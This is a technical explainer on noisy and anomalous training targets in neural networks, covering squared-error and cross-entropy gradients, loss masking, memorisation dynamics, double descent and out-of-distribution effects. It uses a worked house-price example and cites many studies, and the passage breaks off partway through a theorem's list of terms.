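# Noisy and anomalous training targets in neural networks, and the use of loss masking against them

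## What training targets, noise and loss masks are

A neural network learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph or the description of a house, with a training target, the value or label the network should output. Training moves the network's outputs toward the targets as if every target were correct, but many are wrong because annotators mislabel images, sensors break, or clerks type an extra zero. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are corrupt.

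Loss masking is one way to handle suspect targets. It leaves them out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that the network is not trained to fit them. The masking takes a line or two of code, but choosing which targets to mask is harder, because a target that looks wrong may be an error or an accurate record of something unusual.

### From target to gradient step

Seven invented house sales can illustrate training targets, noise and loss masks. House F sold for $280,000, but a clerk typed an extra zero when recording the price. House G is a mansion, and its price is correct.

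| House | Floor area (m²) | Recorded price ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 |
| B | 120 | 240 |
| C | 150 | 300 |
| D | 180 | 360 |
| E | 200 | 400 |
| F | 140 | 2,800 |
| G | 600 | 2,400 |

The floor area is the input x and the recorded price is the target y. From x and its adjustable parameters θ, the network computes a prediction ŷ. The residual is the target minus the prediction, y − ŷ. A loss function turns that mismatch into a single number, and for numerical targets the usual choice is squared error:

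ℓ = (y − ŷ)²

A prediction of 310 for house C gives a residual of −10 and a loss of 100. A prediction of 280 for house F is exactly right, but it gives a residual of 2,520 and a loss of more than six million.

Classification needs a different loss, because "dog" minus "cat" has no meaning. The network gives each class c a score z_c, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one: p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). Cross-entropy is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the target class:

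ℓ = −log p_y

If the target is "dog" and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, compared with about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. Language models use the same loss at every position in a text, where the target is the next token (a word or a piece of one) and the classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary.

Training takes a batch of B examples, averages their losses and computes the gradient, the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise the average loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

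θ_new = θ − η ∇(1/B) Σ ℓᵢ

The learning rate η sets the step size. Song and colleagues write this update with the corrupted label in place of the true one and leave the rest of the formula unchanged, so the update is computed the same way whether the target is 2,800 or 280.

### Four kinds of noisy target

A noisy target differs from the value the input supports. *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2022) lists some causes: experts with too little information, subjective judgements, poor communication, and devices or hospital sites of uneven quality. For training, the most important property of an error is what it depends on.

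The simplest case is uniform, or symmetric, mislabelling. With c classes and a noise rate τ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and changes to each of the other classes with probability τ/(c − 1). With ten classes and 40% noise, 60% of dog pictures are still labelled "dog" and each wrong label appears on only about 4.4%, so the correct label is by far the most common.

Real labeling mistakes cluster among similar classes, so people confuse dogs with cats more often than with fish. In the extreme case, called pair noise, every mislabeled example of a class gets the same wrong label. At 40% pair noise, 60% of a class's examples have the correct label and 40% share one wrong label, so the correct label's majority is much thinner than if the errors were spread evenly across classes. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) gives another reason this kind of noise is harder to handle,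 which is that the wrong labels look plausible.

Both of these models give every dog image the same chance of being mislabelled, whereas instance-dependent noise lets that chance vary with the input. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes it as P(ỹ | x, y), the probability of the observed label ỹ given both the input x and the true label y. A husky in bad light may have an even chance of being labelled "wolf", while a poodle in daylight has almost none. This is closer to how annotators make mistakes, and it means that errors concentrate on difficult inputs.

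With numerical targets, noise is usually an added error, ỹ = y + ε. The spread of ε may be constant or vary from case to case. Noise with varying spread is called heteroskedastic, which *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) defines as noise whose variance depends on the input. For example, Dean De Cock, who compiled *Ames Iowa*, a dataset of 2,930 property sales in one Iowa city from 2006 to 2010, notes that the variation appears to grow with the sale price. A residual of $50,000 that would be alarming for a cheap house may therefore be unremarkable for an expensive one.

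### Anomalies, which may be faults or events

An anomalous target lies far from the value expected for its input. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) traces anomalies in training data to entry errors, software bugs and sensor faults, but also counts rare events that belong to the domain. It defines a sample as anomalous if its input falls where the data are sparse. By this definition house G is an anomaly and house F is not, because F's area of 140 square metres is ordinary and only its target is odd. A search of the inputs alone would therefore flag G, whose record is correct, and miss the error in F.

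A river gauge may read three metres above the forecast because driftwood hit the sensor or because a storm flooded the valley, and the reading would be the same in either case. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) describes a general form of this problem. Many datasets have a long tail of rare subgroups, some with only one example in the training data. Such an example can be statistically indistinguishable from a mislabelled one, although learning it would improve predictions for the rest of its subgroup.

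Deciding whether a target is wrong usually takes information from outside the table of inputs and targets, such as a second gauge upstream, a maintenance log or the deed of sale. Even knowing where a record came from helps a good deal. Capstick and colleagues imagine ten equally large sources, where one produces bad data half the time and the others produce none. A record of unknown origin then has a 5% chance of being bad, compared with 50% for a record known to come from the faulty source.

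### The masked loss

A loss mask gives each target a number mᵢ, which is 1 if the target stays in the loss and 0 if it does not. The masked loss is the sum of the kept losses divided by the number kept:

L = Σ mᵢℓᵢ / Σ mᵢ

The gradient has the same form, Σ mᵢ∇ℓᵢ / Σ mᵢ, so a target with m = 0 contributes nothing to the step, however large its loss. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses this formula to train a speech-transcription model on one window of each text. *CrossEntropyLoss*, the cross-entropy routine in the widely used software library PyTorch, excludes any target set to a reserved "ignore" value and by default averages the loss over the remaining targets.

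Masking experiments can be hard to compare because they may divide the summed loss by different numbers. One method divides by the number of kept targets, so with two of the seven houses masked, each remaining house counts for a fifth of the loss instead of a seventh. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) divides by the full number of targets, so each kept target has the same weight as before and the total shrinks. If a batch has no kept targets, the first method divides zero by zero. TorchLean's *BugZoo*, a catalogue of software bugs, records a report of PyTorch returning "nan" (not a number) in this case.

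For the house data, masking a target amounts to deleting the row, because the floor area is used only to predict that target. In text, however, each token is first a target and then part of the context for predicting later tokens. A loss mask removes the token as a target but leaves it in the context. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about a tenth of the tokens in training text with wrong but plausible ones, then trained language models with an oracle mask, which removes all the wrong targets and no others. The mask undid none of the damage. The masked GPT-2 model did slightly worse than the unmasked one, and the masked SmolLM2 model did about the same. Keeping every loss and marking the same positions as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of the damage. The result shows that a mask may not be enough even when we know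 exactly which targets are wrong. It does not show that masks fail in general, because this kind of corruption does more harm as context than as a target.

Masks can also be fixed or data-dependent. A fixed mask follows a rule set before training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, gives a common example, which is to include only the model's own words in the loss when a transcript also contains output from search engines and other tools. This rule excludes tool output whether or not it is correct. A data-dependent mask is based on an assessment of the targets, made from the data or from the model's behaviour on them. For instance, it may drop the targets with the largest current losses. The training program often recomputes the mask as the model changes, so a dropped target can later return to the loss. Some methods use a weight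 between 0 and 1 instead of a strict choice to keep or drop, as Capstick and colleagues do for whole data sources.

A loss mask excludes some targets from the loss but leaves the input unchanged, whereas masked language modelling hides part of the input. *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which replaces some input tokens with a blank and trains the model to restore them. The loss is computed only on those hidden tokens.

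### Memorisation, interpolation and unfamiliar data

Why would a network bend to a wrong target at all? Large networks have enough capacity to fit single examples one at a time. Memorisation means fitting a particular example's target in a way that does not carry over to other examples. Feldman and Zhang define it by comparing training runs with and without example i:

mem(i) = P(output is yᵢ, trained with i) − P(output is yᵢ, trained without i)

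A training example's memorisation score is how much more often networks output its label when they were trained on it than when they were not. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "truck", and networks output "truck" for it in 95% of runs that included the photograph and 1% of runs that did not, its score is 0.94. An ordinary photograph of a dog scores near zero, because networks can learn its label from the other dog photographs. Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of the training examples in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 0.3 or more. Some of the high-scoring pictures were mislabelled and others were merely atypical, so a high score does not prove that a label is wrong. Memorisation is clearest with random labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) points out that these have no meaningful relation to the inputs, so a network that fits them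 must be memorising.

Interpolation is the limiting case, in which the model fits every training target exactly, including the wrong ones. This sometimes makes its predictions on new data much worse. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) trained five kinds of learner on 4,096 examples, with 15% of the labels flipped on average. All five fitted the training labels almost perfectly, but their error on new data exceeded the unavoidable minimum by between 0.1 percentage points, for a specially built learner, and 13.1, for a full-depth decision tree. For a random forest, the excess was 0.5. None of the five was a neural network, but deep networks can also fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, which is called benign interpolation. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the theory behind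 this debate assumes training data and new data come from the same distribution.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is how well a model performs on data from a different distribution than its training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and target stays the same, as when a model trained on family homes has to price mansions. Under semantic or concept shift, the relation itself changes, as when the market crashes and the same houses sell for half the price.

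### One mask, a typing error and a mansion

Now fit the seven sales with a very small network, which has one price per square metre, w, and a surcharge, v, for each square metre above 300:

ŷ = w·x + v·max(0, x − 300)

Both suspicious targets exceed $1 million, and a simple rule would mask every price above that amount. The next table gives the least-squares predictions for two houses not in the data, with v starting at zero.

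| Targets left out | 150 m² house ($ thousands) | 500 m² house ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 681 | 2,054 |
| F, the typing error | 300 | 1,800 |
| G, the mansion | 681 | 2,270 |
| Both | 300 | 1,000 |

Masking the typing error lowers the predicted price of the 150 m² house from $681,000 to $300,000, in line with its neighbours. nnbma's *Training with anomaly labels in the datasets*, a tutorial for a Python package, shows the same effect in a neural network. It shifts 5% of the target values by between 1 and 5 units, and an oracle mask then cuts the mean squared error on test inputs from 0.0209 to 0.0002. These conditions favoured masking, since the errors were large and the remaining targets had no noise.

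Masking the mansion, house G, as well leaves the estimate for the 150 m² house unchanged but lowers the estimate for the 500 m² house by $800,000. House G was the only example above 300 m², so without it v receives no gradient and the surcharge stays at zero. A test on ordinary houses would miss this. The lower estimate is worse only if other mansions sell the way G did, and one sale is weak evidence of that because G's buyer may have overpaid.

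The Ames data contain a real example of the problem, five odd sales that De Cock points out. Three are partial sales whose prices probably do not reflect market value, and two are very large houses sold at fairly reasonable prices. De Cock recommends that teachers remove every house above 4,000 square feet before giving students the data, which removes all five. But De Cock also tells students never to discard data points just because they are unexpected, with an exception for a model meant only to price typical sales.

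## How noisy and anomalous targets redirect training

Suppose training has already found the right parameters for the seven house sales, w = 2 and v = 4, in thousands of dollars per square metre. Six of the seven predictions then equal their targets, but the extra zero in house F's target leaves a residual of 2,520. The next gradient step therefore comes entirely from the typing error and makes the parameters worse.

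The size of that step follows from the gradient of squared error:

∇ℓᵢ = −2(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)∇ŷᵢ

Here ∇ŷᵢ is the direction of parameter change that raises the prediction for example i fastest. It depends on the input and the network. The target affects the update only through the residual, which sets the update's size and sign. House F has 140 square metres, so its prediction rises by 140 for each unit of w. The gradient for w, averaged over the seven houses, is −2 × 2,520 × 140 / 7 = −100,800. At a learning rate of one millionth, a single step raises w from 2 to about 2.1 and adds 5% to the predicted price of every ordinary house.

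### Random errors and outliers under squared error

Most noisy targets are much less extreme than house F, and many of them partly cancel. To see when, write each target as the correct value fᵢ plus an error εᵢ. The average gradient over n examples then splits into two sums:

−(2/n) Σ (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)∇ŷᵢ − (2/n) Σ εᵢ∇ŷᵢ

The left sum is the gradient that correct targets would give, and the right sum is what the errors add. If the errors average to zero, they largely cancel in any direction that many examples share. But if only one example affects a parameter, there are no other errors to cancel its own.

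A toy model shows both effects. Let the prediction for example i be ŷᵢ = a + bᵢ, where all the examples share a, and bᵢ affects example i alone. Take 100 examples whose correct value is 10 and whose recorded values contain errors of typical size 1. The average of the 100 targets is then off by only about 0.1, and this average is what drives a. Each bᵢ, on the other hand, responds to its own example's error in full. If all the parameters start at zero and training takes very small steps, the average residual r̄ and each example's deviation from it shrink exponentially with training time t:

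r̄ ∝ exp(−2(1 + 1/n)t)

rᵢ − r̄ ∝ exp(−2t/n)

With n = 100, the average residual shrinks 101 times as fast as the deviations, so the network learns the common value long before it fits the individual errors. If training continues until every target fits exactly, a ends near 9.9 and the private parameters hold the rest, including the errors. Training has not changed the private parameter of a new example, so the network predicts about 9.9 for it, and memorising the errors does not harm new predictions in this model.

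Large networks have many near-private directions, meaning parameter changes that affect the output for one training example and barely affect the others. They exist because a photograph has thousands of incidental details, such as a scratch or a stray leaf, that no other training photograph repeats exactly. But a parameter change that fits one photograph's wrong label also shifts the output for any input that resembles it, which is how memorised errors reach new data.

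An outlier differs from random noise because its effect on training is large and in one direction. If nine targets are 1 and one is 11, a constant prediction of 1 fits the nine exactly, but nothing balances the remaining residual of 10. Under squared error the best constant is 2, where nine residuals of −1 offset one of +9. Adding private parameters does not solve the problem. In the toy model, the parameter a ends at 1.82 with the outlier and would end at 0.91 if the tenth target were also 1. The network can fit the outlier exactly and still predict about twice the proper value for new examples.

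This assumes that the 11 is an error. If one case in ten really is 11, the gradient is the same, but 2 is the correct average and a prediction of 1 would be too low.

### Class labels

Cross-entropy limits how hard any one example can push. Differentiating the loss with respect to the class scores, also called logits, gives

∂ℓ/∂z_c = p_c − 1 for the observed label, and p_c for every other class

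The push on the observed label's score is therefore 1 minus the probability the network gives that label, so it never exceeds 1. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, note that a wrong label affects a deep network's gradient only through this difference between probability and label. A mislabelled photograph cannot, then, dominate a batch the way house F does.

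But the pushes from correct examples fade as the network fits them. Suppose a training set contains 100 photographs of dogs, 90 labeled "dog" and 10 labeled "cat", and these are the only two classes. The table adds up the pushes on the observed labels' scores when the network gives every photograph the same probability of being a dog.

| Probability of "dog" | Total push from 90 correct labels | Total push from 10 wrong labels |
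|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

When a tenth of the labels are wrong, the correct labels initially contribute nine times as much to the gradient as the wrong ones. Later in training, once the network assigns the correct labels a probability of 0.99, the wrong labels contribute eleven times as much as the correct ones.

The result depends on whether the network can tell the photographs apart. If it can't, it settles at a 0.90 probability of "dog", where the pushes from the two labels balance. It is then less confident than it should be but still answers "dog" every time. If it has enough near-private directions, each affecting almost only one photograph, it can instead raise its confidence toward certainty on the 90 photographs labeled "dog" and change its answers on the 10 mislabeled ones to "cat" one by one.

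Liu and colleagues prove that this sequence occurs even in a linear classifier trained on two clusters of points, with a fraction of the labels replaced at random. At first all examples have similar weight in the gradient, so the correctly labelled majority determines its direction. Accuracy on the mislabelled points, measured against their true labels, rises. Meanwhile, the gradient terms from correct labels shrink and those from wrong labels grow, turning the gradient toward directions parallel to the true boundary, which do not help separate the classes. There are enough of these directions for the classifier eventually to memorise every wrong label. The proof requires tight clusters and nearly as many input dimensions as examples.

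### From random labels to a two-stage theory

Experiments had shown both parts of this pattern before the theory did. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that deep networks can fit random labels. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that neither the type of model nor the usual regularisation (penalties and other restraints on fitting) explains why large networks predict well, since the same networks can also memorise randomly labelled data. Later in 2017 Devansh Arpit and colleagues reported that networks often learn the structure that examples share before they memorise individual ones. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) cites this finding as a reason for stopping training early.

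*Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks* (2021) tracks one such run over successive epochs, or passes through the training data. For about the first 10 epochs, the error on correctly labelled training data fell along with the test error, while the error on mislabelled data rose slightly. All three then stayed roughly flat until epoch 70. After that, the network fitted both the correct and the incorrect labels, and its test error rose and levelled off at a high value.

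Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, derive two stages of training for a small nonlinear network. Each input has two patches. One contains a fixed pattern μ multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. The other contains random background ξᵢ, which is unrelated to the label and differs between examples. They flip positive labels with probability τ₊ and negative ones with probability τ₋, both below one half. They train a two-layer convolutional network with a fixed output layer by gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy.

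In this setting every gradient step adds some multiple of μ and some multiple of each background to a neuron's weights. The weights therefore always have the form

w = w₀ ± γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σ ρᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

where w₀ is the starting value. The signal coefficient γ measures how strongly the neuron has learned the pattern. The noise coefficient ρᵢ measures how strongly it has learned the background of training example i, so it plays the part of bᵢ in the toy model. Averaged over neurons, and apart from a small remainder, the network's output in favour of the observed label is:

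- γ + ρᵢ if the label is correct
- ρᵢ − γ if the label is wrong

The pattern and the memorised background both push the network's prediction towards a correct label. If the label is wrong, only the memorised background pushes towards it, and the network keeps predicting the true class until the background's contribution, ρᵢ, exceeds the pattern's, γ.

Han and colleagues prove that γ is larger than every ρᵢ at the end of stage one. The network then assigns every example to its true class, even when the label is wrong. Logistic loss equals log 2, about 0.69, when the output is zero, so at this point every correct label has a loss of at most log 2 and every wrong label has a loss of at least log 2. This perfect separation is the theoretical case for small-loss selection, which keeps the targets with the lowest current loss.

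In stage two, the training loss becomes arbitrarily small. The network still classifies the correctly labelled examples correctly, but for a fixed share of the training set, all of it mislabelled, the noise coefficients grow larger than the signal and the network outputs the wrong label. The proof uses the same imbalance as the dog example. Each step changes γ by the total push from correct labels minus the total push from wrong ones, which can turn negative once the network fits the correct labels well. Han and colleagues show that the test error is then at least half the smaller flip rate, 0.5 × min(τ₊, τ₋). If 10% of each class is flipped, the test error is at least 5%. With no flipped labels, the same network fits all the training examples and its test error stays small.

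The bound depends on an unusual test distribution, in which each test input combines the background of a randomly chosen training example with fresh noise. A test input can therefore contain the background of an example whose wrong label the network memorised, and the memorised response then overrides the pattern. Han and colleagues intend this to represent spurious features, which recur in training and test data but have no bearing on the label. An example would be a tree that appears behind every animal a wildlife camera films. The theorem gives no lower bound on the error for test inputs with entirely new backgrounds.

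Other conditions limit what the theory covers. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), compares the strength of the pattern with a background of spread σ in d dimensions. The proof requires n·SNR² to be of constant order. It also requires d to be at least of the order of n², so a thousand examples would require about a million input dimensions. The starting weights and the learning rate must be small, and the chance of a flip must not depend on the input. In practice, nobody can calculate when stage one ends.

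The sequence does appear in networks that don't meet some of these conditions. Han and colleagues trained a VGG network, a standard deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the flipped labels first dropped and then rose to 100%. Maps of the pixels behind each prediction highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, and scattered background at epochs 81 and 121.

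### How long each stage takes

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured the timing on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They replaced a share of the labels with randomly chosen wrong digits and trained a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network, for 200 epochs with the Adam optimiser. The table gives averages over ten runs. An image counts as memorised when the network outputs its wrong label.

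| Wrong labels | Epoch of best test accuracy | 10% memorised | 50% memorised | 90% memorised | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, with 40% of the labels wrong, the network gave the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled images. At 80% noise, it did so for 82.8%. Test accuracy peaked and began to decline several epochs before the network had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels. With clean labels, accuracy peaked much later, at epoch 109 on average.

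Networks took much longer to fit wrong labels than correct ones. In a variant with stochastic gradient descent, networks trained on clean labels took a median of 18 epochs to fit at least 99.9% of the training set, while those with wrong labels in the data took between 113 and 122 epochs.

These timings are for errors spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. Pair noise uses a single wrong label per class, and the network learned this as a pattern, beginning to answer with the next digit for part of each class. At 40% pair noise, it output the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images after one epoch. Baygorrea and Gomes calculated that 19.4% would match even if the network could not distinguish mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones, so the 21% is little evidence of fast memorisation. Correcting for chance matches moved the 10% mark from epoch 1.8 to epoch 6.9.

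When every training label was a randomly chosen wrong digit, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% that guessing would give. The network had learned to avoid the right answer because the labels were consistent only in never being correct. When the labels came at random from all ten digits, test accuracy was 10.1%. Errors that follow a rule do not cancel across examples, and a network can learn that rule as early as it learns the correct one.

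The study covers one small architecture, two simple image collections and artificial noise, so the epoch numbers will not transfer to other projects.

### When wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in modular addition, with networks fitting wrong answers sooner than correct ones in the first epochs. The addition works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible sums, with a share of the answers replaced by random wrong ones, and used the whole training set at every step (full-batch training). The networks fitted the wrong answers sooner with several optimisers, whether or not they were large enough to fit everything, and the gap was greater when there were fewer wrong answers.

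Their explanation compares how much one step lowers the loss per example. If L_r and L_w are the summed losses on right and wrong answers and N_w is the number of wrong answers, the rate for the wrong ones is

s_w = ∇L_w · (∇L_r + ∇L_w) / N_w

with the matching formula for the right ones. Liu and Lu measured both rates at the start of training. The two gradients partly opposed each other, but both rates were positive, and the rate for the wrong answers was higher. In a small group of wrong answers, each one received a stronger push. They suggest that small batches would weaken the effect, because each batch contains different wrong answers and the step that helps one set does little for the next.

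Full-batch training cannot be the whole reason, because Liu and colleagues' linear classifier and Han and colleagues' network also use the full training set at every step, and both learn the correct labels first. The task is a more likely cause. The average picture of a 3 differs from the average picture of an 8, so thousands of correct labels push even an untrained network's weights in a shared direction. Modular addition has no such shared direction at the start, because neighbouring sums have different answers and the rule becomes visible only after the network has built a suitable internal representation. Liu and Lu's learning curves fit this explanation. Their networks reached 100% training accuracy quickly, but test accuracy improved much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Early in training, the networks were therefore memorising right and wrong answers alike, with no advantage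 for the correct majority.

Liu and Lu also report the reversed order on MNIST, but that evidence is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, accuracy after one epoch was 10.87% on the wrong labels and 2.86% on the correct ones. If errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, a network that misclassifies 97.14% of images will match a random wrong label by chance about 97.14/9 = 10.8% of the time. By the second epoch, accuracy on correct labels was 46.29%, and chance would give 6.0% on the wrong ones, close to the 6.47% observed. The network had therefore learned almost nothing after the first epoch and then learned the correct digits first. Chance cannot explain the results for modular addition, where there are 112 possible wrong answers.

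For some networks that add modulo 113 (wrapping around to 0 after 112), there is a known exact solution in which each neuron's weights form a wave over the numbers 0 to 112. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron of their trained networks. The trimmed networks answered unseen sums almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. The full networks had learned the rule, but the parts that fitted the wrong answers outweighed it in the output. The data favour the rule even at 80% noise, because the correct answer still appears in 20% of cases and each particular wrong answer in only about 0.7%.

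A gentler version kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of wrong labels the network reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%. This repair requires knowing the form of the rule in advance. When Liu and Lu instead selected whole neurons without using that knowledge, the gain was much smaller, because the rule and the memorised errors were spread over the same neurons.

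### Signal strength and fixed errors

The order also depends on how strong the shared pattern is. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies nearly the same two-patch inputs, but with a much weaker pattern and no wrong labels. Ordinary gradient descent still fits the training set by memorising backgrounds, and its test error stays at or above 24%. In such data, a low loss early in training does not indicate that the network has learned anything general, so the loss is a poor basis for choosing which targets to mask.

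They then flip a small share of the labels, chosen at random again at every step. This lowers the test error almost to zero when the inputs have enough dimensions. A label that is wrong at one step is usually right at the next, so the updates in each example's private direction partly cancel over time. The noise coefficients therefore stay bounded, while the coefficient of the pattern that all the examples share keeps growing. The training loss never becomes small, because the network cannot fit labels that keep changing. An ordinary annotation error does more damage because it is the same every time the example comes up, so it keeps pushing the weights in the same direction until the network fits the wrong label.

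### Model size and double descent

If wrong targets occupy near-private directions, a network with more of these directions should be able to memorise them with less damage to everything else it has learned. Experiments on model size largely support this. As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak around the size at which it can just fit every training target, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues in which the peak became higher as the share of wrong labels increased. At the peak, the network has only just enough capacity to fit the errors, so it has to change the parameters that carry the shared pattern.

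Liu and Lu found double descent in modular addition, subtraction and multiplication. Past the peak in test error, larger networks did at least as well on unseen problems as smaller ones. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, moved the peak to larger networks. One design did not follow this pattern, and its test accuracy rose and fell irregularly with size. It treated the two numbers in a sum identically, so it always gave the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 and could not fit different wrong answers to them. Stronger weight decay worked better for this design because it discouraged fitting the wrong answers.

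Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show that the second stage reduces accuracy very little in some large networks. They trained image classifiers on 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars, and randomly labelled each car "cat" or "dog". In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the network memorised the cars. Larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every car, and it barely declined afterwards. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

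They also solve a simpler model exactly, and it closely resembles the toy model with a and bᵢ. One component, of strength μ₁, learns the rule that examples share, and another, of strength μ⋆, fits examples individually. If a fraction ε of the labels is random, test error eventually rises only when

μ₁/μ⋆ > [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

The threshold is 1.03 for 10% random labels and 0.55 for 40%, so with noisier data a model needs relatively more capacity for individual examples to fit every label without losing accuracy on new data. Even above the threshold, the drop in accuracy can be small. It is a few tenths of a percentage point across much of the range that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot for one such model.

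They leave open how deep networks reach a similar balance, and many do not reach it. Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptron had about 11 parameters per training image, more than enough to memorise nearly all its wrong labels. At 20% noise, its test accuracy still fell by 12 percentage points between its best epoch and its last.

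## How much damage to expect, within and beyond the training distribution

Baygorrea and Gomes trained a perceptron on MNIST with 80% of the labels wrong, and it finished training at 20% test accuracy. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a small convolutional network on the same digits with about 89% of the labels wrong, and it reached 91%. The noise rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which also depends on the number of correct labels, the length of training and the data the network is later used on.

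### How much random label noise networks tolerate

Rolnick and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled ones for each. On MNIST they went up to α = 100. A random label is right one time in ten, so at α = 100, 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if every label had been random.

| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Network | Test accuracy |
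|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 4-layer convolutional | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 101-layer residual | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 18-layer residual | 70% |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's top five.

Random labels largely cancel out, so a network can still learn from the correct digit's small lead. In the noisiest MNIST data, the correct digit had 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit had 9.9%. Larger batches gave better results, and when Rolnick and colleagues trained with a loss function that simulates an unlimited batch, accuracy did not fall as α, the ratio of random to correct labels, rose.

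This tolerance depends on having plenty of correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 of them at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Larger networks tolerated more noise, while the accuracy of a perceptron without hidden layers fell to 40% at α = 100. Errors that favoured particular wrong digits did little extra harm until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one. Rolnick and colleagues did not study errors that depend on the image, such as mislabelling a husky photographed in bad light, and they tested only on images like those in training.

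Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptron had enough correct labels by Rolnick and colleagues' measure. It had about 6,700 guaranteed correct labels at the equivalent of α = 8, more than three times what the convolutional network needed at α = 10. It scored poorly mostly because it trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels. Architecture probably explains some of the gap too, since fully connected networks lost accuracy faster in Rolnick and colleagues' tests.

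### Noisy labels and shifted test data

Models that do better on data like their training data usually do better on shifted data too. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and it lets them choose a model without testing it on every kind of data it might be used on. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that memorised label noise can reverse this pattern.

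Their first experiment used Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell digits below five from the rest, and each digit's colour is linked to its label. They trained fully connected networks of different widths until each fitted every training label, then tested them on digits with a weaker link between colour and label. With little label noise, the networks that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate on the shifted data, but with more noise this relationship reversed.

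The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site. Sanyal and colleagues linked region to label so that 90% of the training images followed a fixed pairing, such as military facilities with Asia. They then corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and fine-tuned more than 400 networks of various designs, widths and training settings. The OOD test images came from the original collection and were taken after a cut-off date.

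Among networks that interpolated the noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The relation was positive, as usual, among networks that interpolated clean labels, and more weakly positive among networks that trained on noisy labels without fitting them all. Without the planted link, the two accuracies were almost unrelated among networks trained on noisy labels.

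A negative relation makes ordinary model selection risky, because the network with the best validation score may be among the worst once the data shift. The relation does not measure how much the noise reduced accuracy.

### What the theorem requires

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Signal features determine the true label, while nuisance features have no bearing on it. The shift moves only the nuisance features. For any input that the classifier calls positive, the chance that the shift changes the answer is at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

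Γ = (k·w_min·g − C)² / (2k·σ²·w_max²)

The terms are:

- k, the number of nuisance features to which the classifier gives any weight
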